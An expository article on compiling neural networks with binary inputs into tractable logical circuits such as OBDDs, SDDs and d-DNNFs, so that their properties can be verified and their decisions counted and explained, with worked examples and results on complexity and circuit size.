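# Compiling neural networks into tractable logical circuits for verification

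## What it means to compile a network into logic

Compiling a neural network into logic means translating the function it computes, once, into a logical circuit or diagram that lets a computer quickly answer questions that are otherwise hard. These include whether any input produces a forbidden output, how many inputs do, and which features of an input force the decision. The technique comes from knowledge compilation, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies compiled logical forms, their sizes, and the questions, or queries, that each form answers quickly. Its two main uses for neural networks are verification, which means proving that a network has a stated property on every possible input, and the exact explanation of single decisions. The translation can be very slow, and the resulting circuit or diagram very large. Exact compilation has so far worked on small networks with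 yes/no inputs, such as one that separates handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s in images of 256 black or white pixels.

### From neurons to Boolean functions

A neural network consists of neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the input or from earlier neurons, multiplies each by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum. Most modern networks use activations with a continuous range of outputs. The ReLU, for instance, returns the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A step activation instead returns 1 when the sum reaches a fixed threshold, in which case the neuron "fires", and 0 when it does not.

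Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give a small example. A neuron has three inputs A, B and C, each 0 or 1, with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and it fires when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Three binary inputs allow only eight cases, so one can write the whole behaviour down in a truth table.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
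| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The neuron fires on four of the eight inputs. It needs at least one of A and B when C is off, and both when C is on. No sum falls between 0.10 and 0.95, so the threshold could be anywhere in that gap without changing the outputs. The simpler condition A + B − C ≥ 1 produces the same last column. All of these conditions define the same Boolean function, a rule that takes 0s and 1s and returns a 0 or a 1. It is a threshold function because it is true exactly when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a fixed value.

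A step neuron with 0/1 inputs has a 0/1 output, so each layer passes only 0s and 1s to the next. A network of step neurons is therefore a Boolean function of its original inputs, however many layers it has. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) describes a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. One hidden neuron fires when at least two inputs are on, another fires when at least two are off, and a third follows a mixed rule. The output neuron fires when at least two of three conditions hold: the mixed neuron fires, the "two off" neuron fires, and the "two on" neuron does not fire. With three inputs, the last two conditions are equivalent, so they always determine the output and the mixed neuron has no effect. The whole network therefore fires exactly when at most one input is on, which is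 clear from the logical form but not obvious from the weights.

Any classifier with 0/1 inputs and a yes/no answer computes some Boolean function, whatever happens inside it. The step activations matter because they let us translate the network one neuron at a time. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, a 2026 paper on networks that do Boolean logic by design, notes that the hidden units of standard networks typically take more than two values even when every input is 0 or 1. A truth table can't record such a unit's output as a single bit, so this neuron-by-neuron translation doesn't work.

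A binary network, as Shi and colleagues use the term, has 0/1 inputs and step activations, but its weights may be any real numbers. A binarized neural network, or BNN, also restricts the weights to +1 and −1. Each BNN neuron therefore tests whether at least k of n literals are true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. This kind of condition is called a cardinality constraint. For example, adding 1 to both sides of A + B − C ≥ 1 gives A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 2, which holds when at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" are true. Many binary neurons do not reduce to a cardinality constraint. The condition 2A + B + C ≥ 2 holds when A is true or when B and C are both true, and no choice of +1 and −1 weights on those three inputs reproduces it.

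### Claims about every input

The usual way to judge a network is to run it on a sample of inputs and report how often it is right. The three-input neuron has only eight possible inputs, so testing them all amounts to a proof. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A 16 by 16 black-and-white image has 256 pixels, so there are 2^256 possible images, or about 10^77. A machine that had tested a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27 of them. Testing on that scale can find a bad input, but if it finds none, almost all possible images are still unchecked.

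Verification tests whether a claim holds for all inputs, not just a sample, and logic can settle this without checking the inputs one by one. The method is to write a formula that is true exactly when an input violates the claim, then check whether any input makes it true. For the claim that the example neuron never fires when C is on, a violation is an input with C = 1 and output 1. The input A = B = C = 1 is a violation, so the claim is false. The weaker claim that the neuron never fires when C is on and A is off has no violations, so it is true. Deciding whether some assignment of 0s and 1s makes a formula true is called the satisfiability problem (SAT), and a program that decides it is a SAT solver.

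Model counting also computes how many assignments make the formula true. The example neuron has a model count of 4, and exactly one of the four inputs with C on violates the false claim above. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, argue that for trained networks the count is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Their standard property is robustness, which means that every input within a given Hamming distance of a chosen input (the number of bits in which the two differ) gets the same output. Since training is statistical, they expect some bad inputs to exist nearly always, so confirming that there is one gives little indication of how serious the problem is. This seems right for random noise, but one bad input may be enough for an attacker who searches for it.

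Solvers and counters mostly read formulas in conjunctive normal form, or CNF. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a CNF formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". The example neuron in CNF is

(A or B) and (A or not C) and (B or not C).

Each clause rules out one way of having fewer than two of the three literals true. The encoding is more complicated for larger neurons. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard encodings introduce new variables and clauses for every neuron, in proportion to its number of inputs, so a BNN with only a few hundred neurons can become a formula with millions of variables and clauses.

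Size is only part of the difficulty. SAT is an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time on the worst formulas. Binarizing the weights does not help. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether any input makes a BNN output +1 is NP-hard. For any CNF formula, it constructs a BNN that has one neuron per clause and outputs +1 exactly when all the clauses hold, so a fast general method for BNNs would also be a fast general method for SAT. As far as anyone knows, counting is harder still. Shi and colleagues place it with PP, a class of problems that contains all of NP.

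### Paying once

Knowledge compilation moves this difficulty into a one-time translation step. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) describes two phases: an off-line phase that translates a formula into a target form, however much computation that takes, and an on-line phase that answers many queries on the result, each in polynomial time. The computation spent on translation is then spread over all the later queries. A query is tractable on a form when the time to answer it grows only polynomially with the size of the form. However, the compiled form can itself be exponentially larger than the network, so a tractable query can still be impractical, as when a linear-time query runs on a diagram with 10^30 nodes.

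Darwiche and Marquis count a form as compiled only if one can quickly decide whether a formula in that form implies any given clause, which amounts to fixing some of the variables and checking whether the rest is still satisfiable. They reject a quick answer to a single satisfiability question as too little, since one question would not justify the work of compiling. Every network of this kind can be written in CNF, but CNF does not meet the requirement because each check is a new SAT problem. Translating a network into CNF and running a solver is therefore a different method, in which the solver must run again for every question. The usual targets of compilation put extra restrictions on the circuit. An OBDD is a diagram that tests the variables in one fixed order, a d-DNNF is a circuit whose gates obey rules that make counting easy, and an SDD is a stricter d-DNNF that generalises the OBDD.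 *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) lists model counting among the operations that become efficient once a formula is in d-DNNF.

Bertossi and León compared the time compilation takes with the time it saves, using a BNN with 13 yes/no inputs and one hidden layer of 13 neurons that they had trained to label Californian housing blocks as high or low in value. They computed Shap scores, which measure each feature's contribution to a decision, averaged over all subsets of the other features. Turning the network into CNF took 1.3 hours, and the rest of the compilation took less than a second. Computing the scores of all features for 100 housing blocks then took 4.2 minutes on the compiled circuit, against 7.7 hours when they treated the network as a black box. Even with compilation included, scoring 100 blocks with the circuit took less time than scoring 20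 without it.

The experiment shows clearly how compilation can save computation, but it shows almost nothing about how large a network the method can handle. Thirteen binary inputs have 8,192 combinations, which a computer can list almost instantly, and the final circuit had 18,671 nodes, more than twice the number of rows in the truth table. The saving came from a better algorithm for one computationally demanding query. Compilation is indispensable only when the truth table is too large to build but the circuit is not, and it is hard to know whether a given network meets this condition before trying to compile it.

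### Exact, regional and surrogate forms

An answer from a compiled form applies to the network only where the two agree. An exact compilation of the whole function agrees with the network on every input, so any property proved of the compiled form is also a property of the network. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) describes taking a classifier in a form that is hard to interpret, such as a binary neural network, and converting it into an equivalent tractable circuit, even though the conversion can require a lot of computation.

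Compiling the whole function is often unnecessary. Almost all of the 2^256 black-and-white images are meaningless speckle, so a proof that covers them is stronger than most purposes require, and a count over them mostly counts speckle. One can instead compile a function that agrees with the network on a chosen region, such as the 2,796,417 images that differ from a given one in at most three pixels. For the example neuron, the rule "A and B" is shorter than the full rule and exactly right on the four inputs within one flip of A = B = C = 1. It fails on two of the other four inputs, where A or B is on alone. A regional compilation still gives a proof, but only for claims about inputs in that region.

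A surrogate, by contrast, is a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, with no proof that the two agree on any input. The surrogate "fires when A is on" matches the example neuron on six of eight inputs, but it implies that A is always sufficient, and the neuron doesn't fire on A = 1, B = 0, C = 1. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) makes the same distinction between explanation methods that work from the classifier's actual structure and those that only query it from outside. He writes that the outside methods tend to scale better but offer no hard guarantees. A surrogate can itself be a tractable circuit, so getting fast, exact answers from it is no evidence that they are true of the network.

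Shi and colleagues speed up the compilation of a neuron by rounding its weights: they multiply them by a constant and cut off the remaining decimals. The compiled circuit represents the rounded neuron exactly but only approximates the original. The guarantee therefore holds if the rounded network is deployed, but applying it to the original network requires showing that rounding changed no output.

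### Origins

The methods are older than their use on neural networks. Bryant (1986), in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, took an existing kind of decision diagram and required every path to test the variables in the same order. Each function then has exactly one smallest diagram for a given order, so two circuits can be checked for equivalence by comparing their diagrams. He tried the method on logic design verification, and Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, still found most applications in the design, verification and testing of digital hardware. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied the idea to machine learning by compiling naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a weight of evidence for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. A step neuron does the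 same computation, so their algorithm later worked on neurons too. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used compiled classifiers to explain individual decisions. From about the same year, other groups began to encode BNNs in logic, at first mainly for use with SAT solvers. Choi, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Compiling Neural Networks into Tractable Boolean Circuits*, presented the compilation of networks at a workshop in March 2019, and Shih's master's thesis, *Explaining Classifiers* (2019), treated Bayesian classifiers and BNNs together. The neuron compiler in the workshop paper could handle dozens of inputs. A year later Shi and colleagues could handle hundreds, but only with weights of fixed precision.

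## Choosing the compiled form

The usual compilation targets are Boolean circuits of one basic kind, with extra rules about what may feed into a gate. Stricter rules let more queries be answered quickly but can make the circuit much larger, so it helps to decide which queries matter before choosing a form.

The basic kind is negation normal form, or NNF. An NNF circuit consists of and-gates and or-gates, and negation appears only directly on the input variables. The example neuron fires when at least two of "A", "B" and "not C" hold, and one NNF circuit for it is

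[not C and (A or B)] or [C and A and B].

Shi and colleagues note that any circuit of and-gates, or-gates and inverters can be converted into an NNF circuit at most twice its size. But NNF alone makes no query easier, because every CNF formula is already an NNF circuit.

### Decomposability: finding one input

An NNF circuit is decomposable, or a DNNF, when the inputs of each and-gate share no variables. The neuron's circuit above is a DNNF, since "not C" shares no variables with "A or B", and C, A and B are three different variables. The circuit "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is not a DNNF, because both inputs of its and-gate contain A.

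The test for whether any input satisfies a DNNF works upwards from the literals, each of which can be true. An or-gate can be true if any of its inputs can, and an and-gate can be true if all of its inputs can. The and-gate rule relies on decomposability, which means that the inputs to an and-gate share no variables, so any solution for one combines with any solution for the others. Without this property, the rule would fail on "A and not A", where each side can be true alone but the two can't be true together. The test passes over each wire once, so it takes time linear in the number of wires, the usual measure of circuit size.

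Conditioning means fixing some variables by replacing their literals with 0 or 1. It leaves a circuit decomposable, so the same test still works after some variables are fixed. With C = 1 and A = 0, both halves of the neuron's circuit become 0, which proves that the neuron never fires when C is on and A is off. Equivalently, the neuron's function implies the clause "A or not C". One can also list all the satisfying inputs by fixing the variables one at a time and backtracking whenever the test fails.

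### Determinism and smoothness: counting inputs

Counting needs two more properties. An or-gate is deterministic when no input makes two of its branches true at once. The neuron's outer or-gate passes, since one branch requires C and the other requires "not C", but "A or B" fails when both are on. Writing "A or (not A and B)" instead fixes this. An or-gate is smooth when all its branches mention the same variables. The branch "A" says nothing about B, so one replaces it with "A and (B or not B)", which is true in the same cases. The circuit is now

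[not C and ((A and (B or not B)) or (not A and B))] or [C and A and B].

To count the satisfying inputs, one gives every literal the value 1, multiplies at and-gates and adds at or-gates.

| Gate | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| B or not B | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| A and (B or not B) | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| not A and B | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Inner or-gate, joining the two rows above | 2 + 1 | 3 |
| not C and the inner or-gate | 1 × 3 | 3 |
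| C and A and B | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Output | 3 + 1 | 4 |

The result matches the four firing rows of the truth table. Multiplication works because decomposability makes the choices on the two sides of an and-gate independent. Addition works because determinism prevents counting an input twice. Smoothing "A or B" without first making it deterministic gives that gate a count of 2 + 2 = 4, which includes A = B = 1 twice, and raises the output to 5. Skipping smoothing counts "A" as a single case even though B can be 0 or 1, and lowers the output to 3.

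The same pass handles conditions and probabilities. Setting "not C" to 0 counts only the inputs with C on, which gives a count of 1. Setting each literal to its probability gives the probability that the neuron fires. If A, B and C are independently on with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the neuron fires with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85. This helps when most of the inputs in a uniform count would be unrealistic, though real pixels are rarely independent.

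A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic is a d-DNNF. The definition leaves out smoothness because it can be added in quadratic time (Darwiche, 2022, *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*). Determinism is harder to confirm after compilation. Deciding whether a given or-gate in a DNNF is deterministic is coNP-complete, which is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, so a user generally has to trust the compiler to ensure determinism or have it produce extra evidence.

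### Vtrees, SDDs and OBDDs

Decomposability lets each and-gate divide the variables in its own way. Structured decomposability makes all of them follow one plan, a vtree. A vtree is a binary tree with one variable at each leaf, and every and-gate must have two inputs that take their variables from the left and right branches of some node in the tree. Take the circuit

[(A or B) and C] or [A and (B or C)].

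Both and-gates are decomposable, but no single vtree allows both, because the first needs a vtree that groups A with B and the second needs one that groups B with C.

A shared vtree makes it practical to join two circuits with "and". Suppose one circuit contains "p and q" and the other "r and s", where p and r use only variables from the vtree's left branch, and q and s use only variables from its right branch. Their conjunction can be rearranged as "(p and r) and (q and s)", which keeps the two sets of variables apart. Doing this for all pairs of gates takes time proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. Without a shared vtree, left and right variables would mix, and the result might no longer be decomposable.

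The sentential decision diagram, or SDD, adds a stricter kind of determinism. Each or-gate splits all the possible settings of the left-hand variables into separate cases, called primes, and attaches to each case a condition on the right-hand variables, called a sub. Exactly one prime is true for any input. With A and B on the left and C on the right, the neuron becomes

- both A and B are on: fire;
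- exactly one of them is on: fire if C is off;
- neither is on: do not fire.

An OBDD is the special case in which every split separates a single variable from the rest, so each node tests only that variable. Its vtree is equivalent to a variable order. For the example neuron, testing C, then A, then B takes four decision nodes: one for C, one for A in each of the two cases, and a single B node that both cases share. Every other order also gives four nodes, because the neuron's output depends only on how many of "A", "B" and "not C" are true.

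For other functions, the size of an OBDD depends heavily on the variable order. *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (Capelli, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses the multiplexer, in which a few address bits select one of many data bits as the output. With 6 address bits and 64 data bits, an OBDD that tests the address first needs 127 decision nodes. One that tests the data first must distinguish all 2^64 data patterns, because any of the 64 bits might be selected. An SDD compiler can search over vtrees as well as orders, and Bova (2016) reports in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* that compilers often find much smaller SDDs than OBDDs this way.

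Every OBDD is an SDD after a change of notation, every SDD is a structured d-DNNF, and every structured d-DNNF is a d-DNNF. A decision-DNNF is a d-DNNF whose or-gates each test a single variable but don't have to follow a fixed order. The leading d-DNNF compilers, including c2d, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD, typically produce decision-DNNFs, according to *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF*.

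### Matching queries to complexity classes

These restrictions correspond to a series of complexity classes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Its standard hard problem is SAT, which asks whether any input satisfies a formula, and the proof is an input that does. PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of the candidate proofs pass such a check. Its standard problem is MajSAT, which asks whether more than half of all inputs satisfy the formula. A DNNF lets one solve SAT in linear time. A smooth d-DNNF also lets one solve MajSAT, by counting the satisfying inputs and comparing the count with half the total. For the example neuron, the answer to MajSAT is no, because four of the eight inputs satisfy the formula, which is not more than half.

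Two harder problems divide the variables into two groups. In E-MajSAT, the task is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of the second. In MajMajSAT, it is to decide whether most settings of the first group do so. For a network, the first group might be the pixels that an attacker controls and the second the pixels subject to noise. Darwiche's survey gives linear-time methods for E-MajSAT on decision-DNNFs that never test a variable of the first group below one of the second, and for MajMajSAT on SDDs with a vtree that keeps the groups apart. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary SDDs were sufficient for their queries on networks.

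In each case the time is linear in the size of the compiled circuit, which may itself be very large.

### The knowledge compilation map

Darwiche and Marquis compared more than a dozen forms by their size and by the operations that each supports in polynomial time. The table below takes its CNF, DNNF, d-DNNF and OBDD columns from their 2002 comparison. The columns for structured d-DNNFs and SDDs draw on later work that Capelli and colleagues bring together. "Yes" means that a polynomial-time method exists. "Hard" means that none exists unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. "No" means that none exists even if P = NP, and "open" means that the 2002 comparison left the question unsettled. Operations on two circuits assume the same variable order for OBDDs and the same vtree for the other structured forms.

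| Operation | CNF | DNNF | d-DNNF | Structured d-DNNF | SDD | OBDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does any input satisfy it? | hard | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Validity: do all inputs satisfy it? | yes | hard | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it imply a given clause? | hard | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it imply another circuit? | hard | hard | hard | yes | yes | yes |
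| Are two circuits equivalent? | hard | hard | open | yes | yes | yes |
| Counting satisfying inputs | hard | hard | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Listing satisfying inputs | hard | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conditioning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conjunction of two circuits | yes | hard | hard | yes | yes | yes |
| Disjunction of two circuits | yes | yes | hard | no | yes | yes |
| Negation | no | hard | open | no | yes | yes |
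| Forgetting one variable | yes | yes | hard | no | yes | yes |
| Forgetting many variables | hard | yes | hard | no | no | no |

Forgetting a variable means keeping every setting of the other variables that satisfies the formula for at least one value of the forgotten variable. Forgetting can remove the helper variables that CNF encodings add for each neuron. A user who only wants to count satisfying inputs can often leave the helper variables in, because when the network's inputs determine all of them, each satisfying input corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula.

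CNF is easy to produce because the formula for a network is a list of the clauses for its neurons, and joining two lists conjoins them. But the clauses share variables, so an assignment that satisfies one may violate another, and deciding whether all of them can be satisfied together takes search. Checking validity doesn't take search, since a clause is always true only if it contains some variable and its negation, but this check reveals very little about a network. *Trading inference effort versus size in CNF Knowledge Compilation* (2013) covers restricted classes of CNF that support all the queries in the table except counting. This agrees with Darwiche and Marquis's observation that only the deterministic forms on their map allow quick counting.

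Some of the gaps in the d-DNNF column have workarounds. To count the inputs that a network maps to 0, one can subtract the count for 1 from the total number of inputs, without negating the circuit. There is a quick randomized test for whether two d-DNNFs are equivalent, though the map lists no exact one. If the two circuits share a vtree, a simple exact test is to check that each has the same count as their conjunction.

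The "yes" entries for conjunction and disjunction apply to combining two circuits at a time. For SDDs of sizes s and t, the operation takes time proportional to s × t. A compiler that combines the circuits of many neurons has to repeat the operation, and the sizes can multiply at each step, so the final circuit can be large even if every entry in the table is "yes".

### How much size each form costs

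One form is at least as succinct as another if it can represent every function with at most a polynomial increase in size. This compares the smallest circuits in each form, which a compiler may not find.

Bova used the hidden weighted bit function to show that SDDs can be exponentially smaller than OBDDs. The function counts how many of its n inputs are on and, if the count is i, returns the value of the i-th input. For example, 0110 and 1010 each have two inputs on, so the output is the second input, which is 1 for 0110 and 0 for 1010. An OBDD reads the inputs in a fixed order, and it must keep track of many of them because the total determines which one to return. Bryant had already proved that OBDDs for this function need a number of nodes exponential in n, whatever the order.

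An SDD can treat the whole input as one decision with 2n cases. For each i between 1 and n − 1, two cases cover the inputs with exactly i bits on, one where the i-th bit is on and one where it is off. The remaining two cases cover the all-off and all-on inputs. Checking a single case requires only a running count and the value of one known bit, which takes a diagram of size proportional to n², so the whole SDD has size proportional to n³. Bova's proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption.

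Moving from SDDs to structured d-DNNFs also saves size, but it gives up efficient negation. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) constructs functions that have structured d-DNNFs of size n but whose negations need structured d-DNNFs of size about n^(log n), ignoring smaller factors. This quasipolynomial growth is slower than exponential but still severe. With base-2 logarithms, n^(log n) is around 10^30 for n = 1,000. The functions have no small SDDs either, because negating an SDD is quick and every SDD is a structured d-DNNF, so a small SDD for one of these functions would give a small structured d-DNNF for its negation.

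| More succinct form | Less succinct form | Known gap | Unproven assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNNF | d-DNNF | exponential | none now; the 2002 map needed one |
| d-DNNF | SDD | exponential | none |
| Structured d-DNNF | SDD | at least quasipolynomial | none |
| SDD | OBDD | exponential | none |

Darwiche and Marquis cite a more general classical result that no form with a quick clause test can represent every CNF formula in polynomial size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, and they consider such a collapse very unlikely. Changing the form can therefore give some functions a small representation, but almost certainly not all of them.

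We can also infer little from the gaps about any particular trained network. Bova chose the hidden weighted bit function because its OBDDs are large, and there is no general reason to expect a trained network to resemble it. The advantage of d-DNNF is also partly theoretical at present, since the compilers mostly produce decision-DNNFs. Darwiche's survey reports that decision-DNNFs can be exponentially larger than d-DNNFs, and that they are sometimes larger than SDDs and sometimes smaller.

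SDDs are also harder to keep small during compilation. OBDDs are easy to keep small because each function has a unique smallest OBDD for a given variable order. An SDD also has a unique standard form, in which no two cases of a decision have equivalent subs, but Capelli and colleagues note that it can be exponentially larger than the smallest SDD for the same function. Conjunction is also not guaranteed to be quick if the compiler has to return the result in standard form.

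### New forms and faster compilers in 2026

Capelli and colleagues introduced the tree decision diagram (TDD), which avoids this drawback. It summarizes each branch of a vtree with one of several states and combines the states of two neighbouring branches into a state for the larger branch that contains them. For the example neuron, the branch with A and B needs only three states: none on, one on, or both on. TDDs support the same operations as OBDDs. For a given vtree, each function has a unique smallest TDD, which can be found in polynomial time.

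TDDs also have a size guarantee based on treewidth, which measures how far the connections in a formula are from forming a tree. A CNF formula of treewidth k has a TDD with at most 2^k states at each point of the vtree. This guarantee is not much help with a densely connected network. If every neuron in a layer is connected to every input, the treewidth is at least the smaller of the number of neurons and the number of inputs. For 40 neurons and 40 inputs, the limit is therefore at least 2^40 states at each point, though the actual TDD may be far smaller.

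In *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams*, Berkholz and Micun (2026) proved that an OBDD can represent any TDD with at most a quasipolynomial increase in size. TDDs therefore can't be exponentially smaller than OBDDs, as SDDs can, and the hidden weighted bit function is exponentially large in TDD form too. Berkholz and Micun also found a polynomial-time equivalence test for TDDs with different vtrees, which researchers do not yet have for SDDs. They report that TiDiDi, a TDD compiler that joins small circuits into larger ones, did well for a bottom-up solver in the 2026 Model Counting Competition. That makes TDDs worth trying when a compiler has to combine many small pieces and shrink the result after each step.

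Recent progress on d-DNNFs has come from using more computing power. The compiler dkc, from *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF*, splits a formula into cases that can't overlap and sends them to different machines. Because the cases can't overlap, the or-gate that joins the results is automatically deterministic. Each machine keeps its own part of the circuit in memory. On formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 900 seconds each, dkc compiled 113 with 127 workers and 69 with one, while the ordinary compiler d4 compiled 76. Distribution helps with circuits too big for one machine, but a hundredfold increase in workers does little to offset exponential growth.

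### Choosing by the query

Darwiche and Marquis recommend listing the queries and transformations that an application needs and then choosing the most succinct form that supports all of them. For a single yes-or-no question, this usually means giving the CNF to a SAT solver without compiling it. A DNNF is enough to check repeatedly whether a bad input exists with certain variables fixed. Counting bad inputs, computing their probability or sampling them at random needs a d-DNNF.

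An SDD is the better choice for combining circuits after compilation, for instance to compare two networks or to restrict one to inputs that satisfy a separate rule. It also suits compiling a network neuron by neuron, because this requires conjunction, disjunction and negation. If the application needs only conjunction and counting, a structured d-DNNF supports both and may be smaller than an SDD.

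The extra operations that an OBDD supports are often unnecessary. Darwiche (2002) pointed out that d-DNNFs already supported the queries needed for some uses in diagnosis and planning. OBDDs are still convenient for functions whose OBDDs stay small under a good variable order, and Darwiche notes in his tutorial on explainable AI that computing the complete reason behind a decision takes only linear time on an OBDD. When several forms support the queries, it makes sense to compile to more than one under a time limit and keep the smallest result.

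## Compiling a single neuron

A step neuron computes a threshold function, so compiling it means building an OBDD for a condition such as 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. A plain decision tree would need a leaf for each of the 2^n inputs. The OBDD can be much smaller because the inputs already fixed affect the rest of the decision only through their weighted sum. When two partial assignments leave the same condition on the remaining inputs, their paths can share a node. How often this happens depends on the weights, so there are separate constructions for real, integer, and ±1 weights.

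### Real weights: merging equivalent remainders

Chan and Darwiche's algorithm sets the inputs one at a time in a fixed order and keeps a running sum of the weights of the ones that are on. In the example neuron, with the order A, B, C, the sum after A and B are set is 0.95 if only B is on and 1.15 if only A is on. In both cases the neuron fires if C is off and doesn't fire if C is on, so the two paths can share one C node even though their sums differ.

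The algorithm detects such cases without comparing whole subdiagrams by storing an interval with each node. The interval contains every running sum for which the remaining inputs determine the output in the same way. In the table below, each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Inputs set so far | Running sum | Remaining decision | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | the whole function | −0.43 to 0.42 |
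| A = 0 | 0 | fire if B is on and C is off | −0.43 to 0.52 |
| A = 1 | 1.15 | fire if B is on or C is off | 0.62 to 1.57 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | never fire | below 0.52 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.95 | fire if C is off | 0.52 to 1.57 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1.15 | fire if C is off | 0.52 to 1.57 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 2.10 | always fire | 1.57 and above |

The algorithm computes the intervals from the bottom up. For the node at A = 1, turning B off leaves the sum unchanged, so the sum must lie between 0.52 and 1.57. Turning B on adds 0.95 and must bring the sum to at least 1.57, so the sum must start at 0.62 or more. Both conditions hold when the starting sum is between 0.62 and 1.57.

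The search follows one path to the end before starting the next and keeps a list of finished nodes for each depth. Before expanding a partial assignment, it checks whether the running sum falls in a stored interval at that depth. At A = 1, B = 0, the sum is 1.15, which falls in the interval of the existing C node, so the search reuses that node. The finished diagram has six decision nodes, but two of them test C when the output is already determined, and removing them leaves four. Chan and Darwiche skipped this step because it usually shrank their diagrams by less than 5%.

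The interval at the root gives the constants that can be added to the neuron's sum without changing any of its outputs, from −0.43 up to (but not including) 0.42. The truth table has no sums between 0.10 and 0.95, and subtracting these two values from the threshold of 0.52 gives the interval's endpoints. The algorithm finds the interval without listing every input.

Two limits apply to the number of nodes at depth k, where k inputs are set. There are only 2^k ways to set them. The nodes also represent conditions with the same weights on the other n − k inputs, and differ only in their thresholds. Moving a threshold changes the function only when it passes one of the 2^(n−k) possible sums, so there are at most 2^(n−k) + 1 different functions. The total, including the two end points, is therefore at most

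min(2^k, 2^(n−k) + 1), summed over k = 0, 1, …, n.

For three inputs this gives 8, matching the six decision nodes and two end points above. For larger n the two limits cross about halfway down, so the diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes. Building it takes O(n2^(n/2)) time, since a binary search through a list of that length takes about n/2 steps.

This is roughly the square root of the size of the truth table. For 50 inputs, it is about 2^25, or 34 million, and Chan and Darwiche considered 50 features practical. For a neuron that reads 256 pixels, it is about 2^128, or 3 × 10^38.

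Their diagrams for naive Bayes classifiers, which have the same mathematical form, were smaller than the bound. For random classifiers with 30 binary features, the diagrams averaged 66,160 nodes under random variable orders and about 50,100 with the features sorted by influence, against a bound of 98,317. Sorting saved only a constant factor, since going from 25 to 30 features still made the sorted diagrams 5.7 times larger, almost exactly 2^2.5. The diagram for a classifier trained on mushroom data was much further below its bound, with 43,638 nodes against about 10^8. Chan and Darwiche attribute this to the many probabilities of 0 and 1 in the trained models. Such a probability acts like an infinite weight, so one feature can settle the decision. A neuron's weights are finite, so the random classifiers are probably the better guide to neurons.

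The user also has to choose one of n! variable orders. The choice mattered little in Chan and Darwiche's tests, where the worst order gave at most about twice as many nodes as the best. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, avoid this choice by building the diagram one layer at a time. Their method picks each layer's variable by how well it separates firing from non-firing inputs, then merges nodes where similar proportions of inputs fire. The diagram's size is O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)), where the margin ρ is the smallest distance between any weighted sum and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights, with inputs written as +1 and −1. The diagram is therefore small if no weighted sum is close to the threshold. But unlike Chan and Darwiche's algorithm, the method works through all 2^n inputs, so it can't compile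 neurons with hundreds of inputs exactly.

### Integer weights: one node per partial sum

With integer weights, many partial assignments have exactly the same running sum. Shi and colleagues use this to give a different bound. If the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the threshold T are integers, the neuron has an OBDD with O(nW) nodes, and a computer can build it in O(nW) time, where

W = |T| + |w₁| + … + |wₙ|.

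To prove this, first drop any input with weight 0, since it has no effect. Then create a node for each input i and each value s that the running sum can have just before the test of input i. From that node, the path continues to the node for input i + 1, with sum s if input i is off and s + wᵢ if it is on. After the last input, the path ends in 1 if the sum is at least T and in 0 otherwise. Every path carries the correct sum, so the diagram agrees with the neuron on every input.

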